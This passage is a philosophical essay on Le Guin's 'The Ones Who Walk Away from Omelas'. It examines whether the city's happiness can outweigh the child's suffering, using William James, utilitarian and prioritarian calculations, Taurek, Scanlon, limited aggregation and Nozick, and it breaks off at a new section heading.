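# The Omelas question: whether a society that depends on one child's suffering can be good, and what its citizens should do

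## The story of Omelas and the questions it raises

Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* is about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The citizens know about the child. Most stay, but a few walk away and do not return. The story won a Hugo Award, a major prize for science fiction and fantasy, in 1974, and it appears in moral philosophy textbooks alongside papers by philosophers. It raises the questions of whether a society that depends on such suffering can be good and what citizens should do when they learn the truth. Arguments about both questions often depend on small details of the plot.

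### What happens in the story

Le Guin's story opens with the Festival of Summer in Omelas, a bright city by the sea, where processions wind towards a meadow and young people get ready to race their horses. The unnamed narrator often interrupts the description to argue with the reader, insisting that the people of Omelas are happy but not simple. They are intelligent adults who live without kings, slaves, soldiers, clergy or secret police. The reader may choose many of the other details, such as whether Omelas has subway trains or a cure for the common cold, but the narrator claims to know that there is no guilt there.

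The narrator then asks whether the reader believes in this city, supposes that the answer is no, and describes a locked, windowless cellar room about three paces long and two wide. A child sits there, naked and covered in sores. It looks about six but is nearly ten, and it lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day. The child is "feeble-minded", perhaps from birth, or perhaps from fear, malnutrition and neglect. It has not always lived there and can remember sunlight and its mother's voice. It sometimes promises to be good and begs to come out. The people at the door never answer, and one of them may kick it to make it stand. The reader therefore can't suppose that the child has never known anything better, or that the citizens merely fail to help it, since some of them lock it in and kick it.

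Everyone in Omelas knows about the child. Children usually learn of it between the ages of eight and twelve, when they seem able to understand, and many of the young go to look. All the citizens understand that the city's happiness, its friendships, the health of its children, and its harvests and weather "depend wholly" on the child's misery. If anyone brought the child into the sunlight, washed it, fed it and comforted it, then "in that day and hour" the prosperity, beauty and delight of Omelas would wither. Nobody may speak even one kind word to it. The narrator calls these conditions "the terms".

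The young visitors go home in tears or in rage, and some brood for years. Most slowly overcome these feelings by reasoning that freedom would do the child little good, because it is too degraded to know real joy and has been afraid too long to stop. This argument is uncomfortable because the city may well have caused the damage it appeals to. The narrator adds that knowing about the child gives depth to the music and science of the citizens who stay, and makes them gentle with their own children.

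Fewer people leave Omelas than stay. Sometimes a boy or girl who has seen the child does not go home afterwards, or an older man or woman falls silent for a day or two and then leaves. Each walks alone through the gates and across the farmland, towards the mountains. They leave without freeing the child and do not come back. The narrator cannot describe the place they are heading for and admits that it may not exist, but says they seem to know where they are going.

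### What Le Guin leaves open

The narrator of the story says that there are terms, but never says who set them, whether anybody agreed to them, or how this child came to be the one in the cellar. Summaries often say that the citizens struck a deal. Spencer Case's short introduction for students, *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, has them making one with some unnamed party, apparently by dark magic, though nothing in the story supports this. Le Guin did speak of a "bargain" in a 2016 afterword, but the citizens she shows us learn of the terms in childhood, as a fact about the world they already live in. This matters for blame, because people who agreed to torment a child in return for good harvests did something that people who grew up under the terms did not, even if the latter still keep the door locked.

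Le Guin also never says whether the city replaces the child. John Holbo (2018), in *Psychomyths and Thought Experiments*, assumes that it does. The child is about ten, the city is far older, and its towers look likely to stand for a long time, so he pictures a succession of children. If he is right, many children suffer for the city, and the usual description of the case, one person sacrificed for the many, fits less well. The inference is fair, because the custom of telling the young seems settled, and a citizen of forty who learned the truth at ten cannot have learned it about the present child, who is not yet ten. Still, the narrator mentions no earlier child and no successor, so anyone whose argument depends on the number of victims should state whether they assume one child or many.

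The story is even vaguer about what would follow a rescue. The narrator predicts the end of prosperity, beauty and delight, but does not say that anyone would die. Harvests and children's health also depend on the terms, so hunger and sickness are a natural guess, but Omelas might equally become an ordinary town with ordinary troubles. As Case remarks, we do not know what things were like before. In the afterword, Le Guin gave a much harsher version, in which everybody else will begin to suffer "as hopelessly as the child does now". That goes beyond the wording of 1973. Condemning thousands of people to the misery of the cellar is far worse than ending their perfect happiness, so anyone judging a rescue has to specify which outcome they mean.

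Le Guin shows citizens only two choices, staying and leaving. The young people who visit the child wish they could rescue it but talk themselves out of trying, and they keep their rage private. Nobody in Omelas asks in public whether the terms could change, tests whether they hold, or offers to take the child's place. Later writers have imagined other responses. N. K. Jemisin's characters stay and fight, and Isabel J. Kim's rebels kill the child. Readers also wrote to Le Guin to say what those who leave ought to do instead. She answered that the dependence on the child is the rule of this game, and that one can only play a game by following its rules. Her answer settles what would happen if somebody let the child out, but not whether somebody should, and Le Guin said that the story asks a question and does not answer one.

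Some readers doubt that a story with such a rule can teach anything about ethics. The novelist John Crowley, commenting under Holbo's essay, objected that problems in ethics ought to generalise, and that a child's suffering could not possibly produce a city's happiness. Holbo distinguishes a thought experiment, which attempts a proof, from a "psychomyth", Le Guin's word for a tale set outside history and time. Crowley's objection is a strong one against drawing policy directly from Omelas, but a weaker one against using the story to examine a principle. The principle that enough happiness can justify any misery applies to impossible cities as well as possible ones, and Omelas shows what a person who holds it has accepted.

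### William James's lost soul

The story is subtitled "Variations on a theme by William James", after the American philosopher and psychologist. In a note to the story in her collection *The Wind's Twelve Quarters* (1975), Le Guin recalled that she started with only the word "Omelas", which she got by reading a road sign for Salem, Oregon, backwards. She credited the idea of the scapegoat to James and explained that she had forgotten meeting it in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan Karamazov asks his brother a similar question.

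In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), an address to the Yale Philosophical Club, James separates three questions. The psychological question is where our moral ideas come from, the metaphysical question is what words like "good" and "obligation" mean, and the casuistic question is how to rank competing goods. The passage Le Guin borrowed comes from his discussion of the psychological question. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and their followers had traced moral ideals to their association with bodily pleasure and relief from pain. James thought this explained a good deal, but not everything. Usefulness does not fully explain why people love music or fear heights, and James believed the same was true of many moral feelings.

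One of William James's examples is a world that outdoes every utopia, with millions of people kept permanently happy on the one condition that a "certain lost soul" at the far edge of things lead a life of lonely torture. James says we might feel an impulse to seize this happiness, but we would also immediately feel how "hideous" it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting such a bargain. The arrangement is as useful as any could be, so its usefulness cannot explain our revulsion. He concludes that a separate sort of emotion must be at work.

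James's argument is about where a feeling comes from. To prove that accepting the bargain would be wrong, one would also need to show that the feeling is a trustworthy guide. James calls this kind of happiness hideous only when the people enjoying it know about the bargain and accept it. The small children eating pastry at the festival in Omelas do not know about it yet, though their elders do. The philosopher Ruth Anna Putnam found James's passage memorable and opened *Perceiving Facts and Values* (1998) with it.

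The lost soul does not fit comfortably with the rest of James's ethics. Later in the address James concludes that "the essence of good is simply to satisfy demand", and that every demand by any creature, however weak, creates some obligation. Since the world cannot satisfy every demand, the best act is the one that leaves the least total dissatisfaction. He adds that there are no absolute evils. Michael Slater, in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, reads this as a form of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good their results are. Utilitarianism, the doctrine of Bentham and Mill, is the form of consequentialism that says the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, where a person's welfare is how well their life goes. James counts demands rather than welfare, but with millions of people's demands on one side and a single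 sufferer's on the other, his rule seems to justify the bargain he expects us to find hideous.

A defender of James could say that the revulsion is itself a demand and must be counted with the others. If millions of people would hate their happiness once they knew it depended on a child's suffering, the arrangement leaves a great deal of dissatisfaction. But then the verdict depends on the onlookers' discomfort, and most people in Omelas get over theirs. After that, little counts against the arrangement except what the child wants. A better defence uses James's preference for the more inclusive side in any conflict, the side that does some justice even to the interests it defeats. Omelas fails that test badly, because its terms forbid giving the child anything at all. However, James was advising people to look for arrangements that satisfy both parties, and the terms of Omelas rule those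 out.

Putnam, in *William James and Moral Objectivity*, points out that James offers no guidelines for weighing demands against each other. Without them, nobody can show that the wishes of the happy millions outweigh one person's plea for the torture to stop, or the reverse. Slater finds a related gap, since James does not make clear whether to satisfy as many desires as possible or as many ideals. Strictly, the lost soul does not contradict James's rule, because the example describes a feeling and the rule is a way to choose. But James never returns to the example to say what someone should do when the feeling conflicts with the sum of satisfied demands, and every thoughtful citizen of Omelas faces that conflict.

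Le Guin's changes make the case harder. James expects people to recoil at once, but most of her citizens accept the terms, and her narrator calls the departure of the others "quite incredible". Shoshana Knapp (1985), in *The Morality of Creation*, takes this as an apparent refutation of James's belief in an innate human decency. That is probably too strong, because an invented city is not evidence of what real people feel. But the story does offer a plausible alternative, in which people are shocked at first and then get used to the arrangement. Le Guin also moves the victim from a remote place to a cellar in the citizens' own city. Her citizens have benefited from the bargain since birth, whereas James imagines people who could still refuse it.

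### Joy's reading: a victim for the reader's benefit

In a July 2026 essay for *Typebar Magazine*, Alexander B. Joy rejects the assumption behind all of this, that the child is a fact about Omelas. He reads the story as being about happiness and our inability to picture it without a victim. The narrator describes a joyful city, sees that the reader does not believe in it, and only then introduces the child, as a device to make the city believable. The narrator then asks whether the citizens are not "more credible" now. Joy takes this question as an accusation that we find a tortured child easier to believe in than a happy town. In his view, those who leave are rejecting this habit of mind and walking towards a society that the narrator cannot describe because readers cannot yet imagine it. He thinks that philosophers who debate whether the city's happiness justifies the child's suffering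 have missed the point, and that Kim has too in her sequel.

The order of events in the story supports him, as does an early passage in which the narrator complains of a bad habit of considering happiness stupid and only pain intellectual, and calls this "the treason of the artist". Joseph Brenner, another commenter under Holbo's essay, proposed much the same idea in 2018, and Knapp had already argued in 1985 that the reader, whom the narrator invites to help invent the city, shares the guilt for what is in it.

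But Joy goes further and infers that the child is not real and not part of Omelas, which the text contradicts. The narrator lets the reader decide whether Omelas has trains, drugs and orgies, and even what sex the child is and where the cellar is. The child's existence and the terms of its suffering are not optional, because the citizens all know that it is there and that it has to be there. If asking the reader to believe in the child were enough to make it unreal, the festival would be unreal too, since the narrator also asks us to believe in that. Joy's reading also makes the ending hard to explain, because the young people who leave do so after going to see the child. If the child were not in Omelas, they would have seen nothing and would have no reason to go.

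Le Guin's remarks do not settle the matter. In the afterword she treated the child's suffering as the rule on which everything else in the story rests, which counts against Joy's reading. But she also wrote that a story may have no definitive reading and that a reader may find a valid meaning the writer never intended. Joy is convincing about why the child appears when it does. He also usefully warns philosophers that the story provides no evidence that happiness needs a victim, since Le Guin stipulates that it does in Omelas. Anyone who accepts that stipulation, even for the sake of argument, still has to say what the citizens ought to do.

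### Four meanings of "a good society"

People who disagree about whether Omelas is good may be answering different questions. One question is whether it has the best total outcome. A consequentialist compares the city as it is with the alternatives open to it. A utilitarian does this by adding up the happiness of thousands and the misery of one child, then comparing that sum with the total welfare that would follow the child's release. Case writes that if imprisoning the child creates more happiness overall, a utilitarian would say that it is right. A city with the same festivals and no suffering child would be better still, but the terms of the story rule it out.

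A society can have a high total of happiness and still be unjust, because the total does not measure whether anyone has been denied what they were owed. The narrator uses the word "justice" inconsistently. The young weep at a "bitter injustice" and stop weeping when they perceive "the terrible justice of reality", which seems to mean only that things cannot be otherwise. Holbo doubts that injustice is the main problem with Omelas. He argues that the objection is to the suffering itself, and points out that children make the most powerful examples although they have no more rights than anyone else. One could reply that children are also the least able to consent, to deserve punishment or to escape, and that these are considerations of justice.

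"Good" can also describe the lives that a society's members lead. The narrator says that thousands of people in Omelas live very well, and describes them as wise, affectionate and free of guilt. The child, who also lives there, does not live well. It is also uncertain whether a life can be good when the person living it knows that it depends on the child's suffering and feels no guilt. Knapp distrusts the narrator on this point. The same narrator says that the citizens know they are not free, even though some of them walk out through the gates.

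Finally, a good society may be one that a decent person can belong to. This question concerns the citizen's own position, and the other three do not settle it. A decent person might stay in an unjust city to look after a family or to try to change the city. Another might accept that Omelas has the highest total well-being available and still be unable to live there. Case suggests that those who leave may be in this second position, agreeing that freeing the child would have unacceptable consequences but refusing to take part in its abuse.

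## Whether the city's happiness can outweigh the child's misery

### The utilitarian case

Utilitarianism gives the citizens their clearest argument for keeping the child in the cellar. The philosopher Andrew Bassford, in *Conscientious Utilitarianism*, divides the classical version into three claims: consequentialism, hedonism (pleasure and pain are what make results good or bad) and impartialism (everybody's pleasure and pain count equally). Reaching a verdict on Omelas requires two more premises. One is aggregation, adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what is better or right. Bassford points out that an impartial theory need not include it. The other is the factual premise that the city contains more happiness now than it would after the child's release, and that there is no third option. Together, these five premises imply that the citizens should keep the child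 in the cellar.

Le Guin's narrator reasons in much the same way, and objects that a rescue would throw away "the happiness of thousands for the chance of the happiness of one". Bentham wrote a rhyme to help people remember what to count when adding up pleasures and pains. It includes the advice "If pains must come, let them extend to few", and in Omelas they extend to one child.

A critic needs to reject only one premise of the argument that the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery. Anyone who thinks the child has a right not to be used in this way will reject consequentialism. Rejecting hedonism makes little difference, because the citizens also gain health, friendship and knowledge from the bargain, and most other accounts of welfare count these too. Impartiality is worth keeping for the child's sake, since without it parents could put their own children first. Most of the dispute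 about outweighing is about the remaining premise, aggregation, and whether and when we may add up different people's gains and losses.

### A city of 100,000

Le Guin says only "thousands", so the numbers here are invented. Suppose Omelas has 99,999 citizens with a welfare of 80 each, and one child at −1,000. If somebody frees the child, each citizen's welfare falls to 50 and the child's rises to 5. The child's figure is only 5 because the citizens believe it is too damaged to get much good from freedom. That belief matters less than they suppose, because nearly all of the child's 1,005-point gain comes from the end of its misery.

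| Rule | Keeping the child | Releasing the child | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 7,998,920 | 4,999,955 | keeping |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | −1,000 | 5 | release |
| Extra weight for the worse off, k = 50 | about −485,085,000 | about 63,200 | release |
| Extra weight for the worse off, k = 200 | about 32,800 | about 22,100 | keeping |

Total welfare is almost three million points higher if the child stays confined. A reader may think −1,000 far too mild a figure for the child's misery, since it cancels out the happiness of only twelve or thirteen citizens, but making it a hundred times worse would not change the result. Release has the higher total only if the child's welfare is below −2,999,965, about three thousand times as bad as the original figure. In a city ten times the size, it would have to be roughly ten times worse again, while in a village with 33 other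 people, release would have the higher total. Even if release took only two hundredths of a point from each citizen, confinement would have the higher total, because the losses would add up to about 2,000, nearly twice what the child would gain.

Ranking outcomes by the position of the worst-off person favours release, because 5 is better than −1,000. But this rule ignores almost everything that happens to everyone else, so it would favour release even if all 99,999 citizens fell to −999. If release reduced even one citizen to the child's present misery, the worst-off person would be at −1,000 either way, and the rule would favour neither outcome.

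Prioritarians add up everybody's welfare but give extra weight to people who are badly off. One way to do this is to replace each person's welfare, w, with the value 1 − exp(−w/k). A welfare of zero then has a value of zero, no happy person counts for more than 1, and there is no limit to how much a person's misery can count. Smaller values of the constant k give more priority to the badly off. With k = 50, a slight improvement in the child's life matters about 2.4 billion times as much as the same improvement in a happy citizen's, and releasing the child is the better outcome. With k = 200, it matters about 220 times as much, and keeping the child locked up is better. The result changes when k is about 104. Prioritarians therefore can't decide whether the child should be released without specifying how much priority the worse off get, and it is hard to see how to choose that amount without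 first deciding which outcome seems right.

### Whether numbers count at all

John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that we should add up different people's losses. He imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think we should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David and that somebody urges him to give it up for that reason. David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five would lose more by dying than he would. If all six were strangers and the drug were Taurek's, he would flip a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

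Taurek contrasts people with objects. If fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. A person's loss matters to him because of what it means to that person, and nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses. Minor headaches in many people do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He thinks it contemptible for a crowd to ask someone to bear a great pain so that each member can avoid a smaller one, when no member could decently ask for this on their own.

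In the worked example, no citizen loses more than 30 points if the child is released, and the child gains 1,005. No single citizen could give the child a good reason to stay in the cellar for that citizen's sake. On Taurek's view, neither could 99,999 citizens. But he does not say that we must always help the person who would lose most. He thinks that nobody has to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, and that a third party may side with the person who would lose the arm. This could lend some support to a citizen who cares more about her own family than about the child, although Taurek allows that the gap between two losses may be too large for such a preference.

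The obvious difficulty with Taurek's view is that few people could believe it right to flip a coin between saving one life and saving a million. The online essay *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that Taurek's concern for individuals counts against his own view. Someone who wants two separate things would rather have both than one, and someone who cares about each of fifty people has fifty separate wishes, one for each person to be saved. If the other forty-nine make no difference to what a rescuer does, the rescuer does not seem to care about each of them. This argument is persuasive when everyone faces the same harm, but it does not show that many slight wishes should outweigh one desperate one, which is closer to the problem in Omelas.

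### Jones and the football match

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses an example to consider whether many people's enjoyment can outweigh one person's suffering. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the staff would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon concludes that the staff should free Jones at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

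Adding up welfare gives a different answer. If the interruption lowers each viewer's welfare by a hundredth of a point and the shocks lower Jones's by 200 points, the staff should leave him there when there are more than 20,000 viewers. Most people find this absurd, and the example is hard to dismiss as fantasy because everything in it could happen.

Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that consequentialists should nevertheless accept conclusions of this kind. In his more extreme example, he concludes that it could be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare some vast but finite number of people another hour of mild headache. He supports this with a chain of harms, each a little less serious than the one before. Enough severe mutilations are worse than one death, a still larger number of some lesser injury is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken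 ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death. A similar chain could run from the child's suffering in Omelas to a huge crowd missing a parade.

Norcross considers two ways to break the chain and finds both implausible. We could claim that some misfortune is worse than any number of any lesser misfortune. If death were like that, it would be better for every sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation than for one person to die. Or we could deny that "worse than" is transitive. A trolley driver who had to choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches might then find each option worse than one of the others, and so have no permissible choice.

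Norcross also thinks most of us already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, and drivers would lose only some convenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. He considers whether the victims of fast roads differ from the person killed to prevent headaches, perhaps because they voted for the government that set the limits, benefited from those limits, or chose to take the risk. But many are children, who did not vote and had no say in how they travelled, and others die from the extra pollution without going near a car.

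Like the child in Omelas, the children killed on the roads have no vote and no choice. But faster roads also get patients to hospital and food to shops, so the benefits may be more serious than Norcross allows. The deaths also do not help drivers arrive sooner, and drivers would be glad if everybody survived, whereas in Omelas the misery itself produces the happiness. If only the totals of happiness and misery count, this difference has no weight, but it may matter a good deal to whether the citizens wrong the child.

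### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers look for a position between Taurek's and Norcross's. Patrick Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes a choice between saving one person from death and saving a larger number from paralysis, and a second choice in which the larger number face only a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death but that no number of headaches would. This is limited aggregation, the view that many smaller claims can outweigh one larger claim only if each is serious enough to be compared with it. Scanlon expresses the idea by asking whether a lesser harm is "relevant" to a greater one.

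Alex Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops the most precise version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength. The title of another of his papers, *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do* (2014), gives an example of which claims are relevant when a life is at stake.

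Voorhoeve argues in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with somebody who puts her own ability to walk before a stranger's life. It would be much harder to sympathise with a viewer who wanted to see the whole match while Jones was receiving shocks.

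Limited aggregationists also have an answer to Norcross's chain. Most of them make claims about whom we should help, not about which outcome is worse. Tomlin argues that we have no reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, because the right choice can depend on what the alternatives are. A consequentialist can't give this answer, because consequentialists derive what we should do from which outcome is better.

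Joe Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, raises a more serious problem, which James Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains with hospital wards. Suppose that a lost finger is too slight to count against a death, but that five lost limbs outweigh a death. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger, so we should help Ward A. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and only five arrive in Ward B. If we weigh the five limbs in Ward B against the death, and the thousand fingers against the hundred limbs in Ward A, Ward B's injuries outweigh Ward A's in both comparisons. We should now help Ward B, although Ward A has gained far more patients with the same injury. Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd.

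Comparing the claims in a different order avoids this result but leads to another odd one. Taken separately, the five limbs outweigh the death, and the thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But suppose we have to choose between helping both losing groups and helping both winning groups. The cases of paraplegia now outweigh the five limbs, which leaves only fingers to set against the death, so the two losing groups win together. Hart accepts this. He thinks that claims can interact, just as a football team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side, partly because it is more respectful to tell someone that she lost to people with similar injuries than to people with trivial ones.

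Horton objects that this sort of view makes our duties depend on accidents. He imagines a rescuer who chooses between the groups by pressing buttons. On such a view, her duty depends on whether her arms are long enough to press two at once. Hart answers that the length of her arms is irrelevant, and that we should treat the choices as one only when the first limits what we can do in the second. Horton has since argued, in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), that cases involving risk show that no adequate view of this kind is possible. Patrick Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same argument works without risk, and that it relies on doubtful principles about how choices made at different times must fit together.

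The hospital puzzle does not arise in Omelas, because it requires claims of different strengths on both sides, and the child is alone on one side. But it is still a reason to be cautious about the principle, even when we like what the principle implies in a simple case.

### Whether Omelas is like the transmitter room

Hart thinks that, on an ideal limited view, we should save Jones from his shocks, but should also save enough people from paraplegia rather than save one person from death. Omelas can seem like a larger version of Jones's case, with a festival in place of the football match. In the worked example, each citizen would lose 30 points if the child were freed, and the child would gain 1,005. The child also starts from a far lower level than the citizens, and its misery has no end, whereas Jones would have to wait only an hour for relief. If a loss of 30 points is too small to be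 relevant, none of the citizens' claims count against the child's, and the child should be freed.

But the citizens' harvests and their children's health depend on the terms too, not just the festival, and an average loss of 30 could include much larger losses. Suppose that 900 citizens fell to −500 through illness or hunger, while the others fell only to about 55. The average would still be about 50, so total welfare would be almost the same as if everyone had lost 30, but 900 people would each lose 580 points. Those losses seem serious enough to compare with the child's, and two of them together would outweigh it, before any weighting for how badly off each person is. A limited aggregationist would then probably agree with the utilitarian that the child should stay in the cellar.

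This could apply even if the rescue merely turned Omelas into an ordinary town. Children in ordinary towns fall ill, and some of them die. If the children of Omelas owe unusually good health to the terms, then some who would have lived will probably die after the rescue. Limited aggregation lets us disregard the pastries and the processions, and perhaps the music too, but not the sick children, so Omelas is unlike the transmitter room even on a mild reading of the terms.

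A defender of the child could reply that nobody knows which children would fall ill, so each family faces only a small extra risk, while the child's misery is certain. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka applies limited aggregation this way, refusing to add up many people's low risks of death against one person's certainty of serious harm. On the other side, Norcross argues that a law condemning two people to be chosen at random tomorrow is no better than a law condemning two people chosen at random today. If some children in Omelas will almost certainly die, it is hard to justify giving their deaths little weight because nobody could name the victims in advance. Limited aggregationists disagree about whether to discount such deaths, and their verdict on Omelas depends on the answer.

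Limited aggregation therefore gives less support to the common reaction to Omelas than it first seems to. Someone who thinks the arrangement is wrong, however many sick children it saves, needs an objection to how the citizens treat the child, and that objection is compatible with any view about adding up claims. As Tomlin points out, we could accept that enough headaches outweigh a death when deciding whom to save, and still deny that we may kill someone to prevent the headaches.

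### Three utilitarian replies

Case mentions that some people take Omelas as a counterexample to utilitarianism. One reply is to accept that the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery, as Norcross accepts the similar verdict about headaches. A utilitarian who accepts this should still object to any kick that the terms do not require, since the narrator never says exactly how miserable the child has to be. But suppose a town without such terms had a welfare level of 50, and somebody reliably offered its people life as in Omelas in return for one child. Total welfare would then favour finding a child and locking it up, which is harder to accept than the conclusion that the present citizens of Omelas should leave things as they are.

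Another reply is that we should not trust our intuitions about impossible cases. We learned to condemn cruelty to children in a world where it never improves the harvest, and we may find it hard to accept, even for the sake of argument, that it does in Omelas. We are also bad at imagining large numbers. Norcross observes that people donate generously when television shows one child who needs an operation, and that a disaster threatening thousands may attract less money. Le Guin describes the child's sores and its fear of the mops, but most of the people who benefit appear only as part of a crowd.

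This reply has some force, because a vivid description can make one person's suffering seem more important than equal suffering elsewhere. But a vivid description may also correct a mistake, since we learn very little about life in the cellar from a figure of −1,000. The reply also does not help with the case of Jones, whose accident could happen in any television station. If we still think that the staff should free him however large the audience is, the impossibility of Omelas cannot fully explain our reaction to it.

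The remaining reply is to judge rules instead of individual acts. Bassford explains its appeal with a familiar example in which a surgeon could save five patients by taking the organs of a sixth, who has not consented. A rule utilitarian can forbid the operation, even though it seems to have the best result when judged on its own, because taking people's organs without their consent generally does harm.

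Bassford argues that this solution fails in Omelas. He describes the act as torturing a child for the sake of a utopia. Since the terms guarantee the utopia, acts of that kind have the best results, and a rule permitting them would produce more happiness than a rule against them.

A rule utilitarian could object that this description is too narrow. A simple rule against torturing children probably does more good in the world than a rule with exceptions, because people who believe they have found a justified exception are almost always wrong. Bassford considers a rule of this sort in a note and replies that a utilitarian can defend it only by showing that following it increases total pleasure, which it does not do in Omelas. This reply is convincing for a city whose people know that the terms are real, because a rule utilitarian would have to ask them to obey the rule even though it makes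 their city worse by the theory's own standard.

### Bassford's appeal to conscience

Bassford's own solution starts from the narrator's remark that there is no guilt in Omelas. He takes it as a criticism of the citizens who stay. In his view, they lack a proper conscience, while those who leave are following theirs. He also draws on Mill, who in *Utilitarianism* (1863) described conscience as the pain we feel when we violate a duty and treated it as the ultimate source of morality's hold on us. Bassford proposes that we first rule out every act that conscience forbids and then choose the remaining act with the greatest expected utility. This allows a trolley driver to turn a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, but it forbids the surgeon to take the patient's organs. It also forbids the citizens to accept the terms or to stay in Omelas once they know about them.

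Bassford does not think that Mill's account of conscience can support this proposal. If conscience is only a painful feeling, a citizen can remove the obstacle by getting rid of the feeling. The best course would then be to stay in Omelas and learn not to mind, as most of the citizens do. He therefore turns to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who divides conscience into three parts: a grasp of the most general moral principles, which everyone shares and nobody can silence; the judgement that applies these principles to particular acts; and the guilt we feel when we ignore that judgement. The people of Omelas have silenced only their guilt, so they still act against conscience. On this view, conscience detects a natural law, and Bassford says that utilitarians may leave out the religious part of the idea. Where the law is too general to settle a question, such as how long a murderer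 should spend in prison, they can go back to adding up welfare.

Bassford's formula also suggests why his utilitarians walk away instead of opening the cellar. If conscience permits both, leaving clearly scores better, because the city loses almost three million points if the child is freed and very few if one person leaves. But this assumes that conscience permits someone to walk away from a child who is begging to come out, and Bassford gives no separate argument that it condemns staying but allows leaving. The citizens' own moral views don't support this distinction either, since the narrator says that to free the child "would be to let guilt within the walls indeed", which makes the rescuer the guilty one. Bassford can say that the citizens have misapplied principles they share with everyone else, but he then needs a way to tell whose judgement is wrong.

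Bassford describes his theory as "partly consequentialist, but also partly deontological". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. He thinks his theory departs from utilitarianism no more than rule utilitarianism does, but it departs further. Rule utilitarians justify their rules by the welfare the rules produce, whereas the authority of Bassford's natural law does not depend on welfare. In Omelas, that law overrides a difference of almost three million points. His theory is therefore not utilitarian, and a utilitarian who adopts it has given up the claim that a large enough total welfare can justify keeping the child in misery.

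## Whether the child is wronged even if the total is higher

Many people would condemn Omelas whatever the totals were. They think the citizens wrong the child. To wrong someone is to give that particular person a complaint against you, which is more than making their life go badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) says deontology has the advantage of being able to explain such complaints, because it is mainly about duties to particular people. But deontologists disagree about what the child's complaint would be, and any account of it has to be compatible with the cases in which most of us accept that a few people will suffer for the benefit of many.

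### Losses without compensation

A patient puts up with pain at the dentist to avoid a toothache later, and the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer and another may benefit. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

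Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Essential Scholars (2022) quotes in its guide to his work. A student who skips a party to study for an exam gives something up for her own greater good. A society cannot do this, because it is not an additional person who enjoys the benefit later. Nozick writes, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Describing Omelas as giving up a little to gain a lot is therefore misleading, because the child loses almost everything and other people gain. The guide also takes from Nozick the principle that people acting together may not do what none of them could rightly do alone. If no farmer may lock up a child to improve his own harvest, a hundred thousand people may not do it to improve theirs.

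This argument assumes that a loss is unjustified unless the person who bears it gets something better in return, which is too strong. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated losses. Rawls's own theory often requires the wealthy to bear such losses. Chappell and Meissner add that the people who benefit are also separate individuals with one life each, so it is hard to see why the loser alone should have a veto. We can also compare losses without imagining society as a giant person. According to a reply to Nozick in the collection *Reading Nozick* (1981), we need only believe, as most people do, that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one.

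A related worry is that utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness, so that breaking one does not matter if its contents go into another. Chappell and Meissner answer with the example of an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She can value each painting separately and mourn the one she destroyed. A utilitarian citizen could likewise keep the child in the cellar and grieve for that child in particular. This seems right, and it describes some of the young people in Omelas fairly well. But their grief does the child no good, and the terms forbid them even to tell the child they are sorry.

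Taxation is still a poor match for Omelas. A rich taxpayer usually remains better off than the people her money helps, while the child is far worse off than anyone who benefits from its misery. But if that is the only difference, the objection to Omelas is just that the loss is very large and falls on the worst-off person. Prioritarians already give such losses extra weight, and on their view enough beneficiaries might still outweigh the child's loss. An objection that holds for a city of any size has to concern how the citizens get their happiness.

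### Using the child

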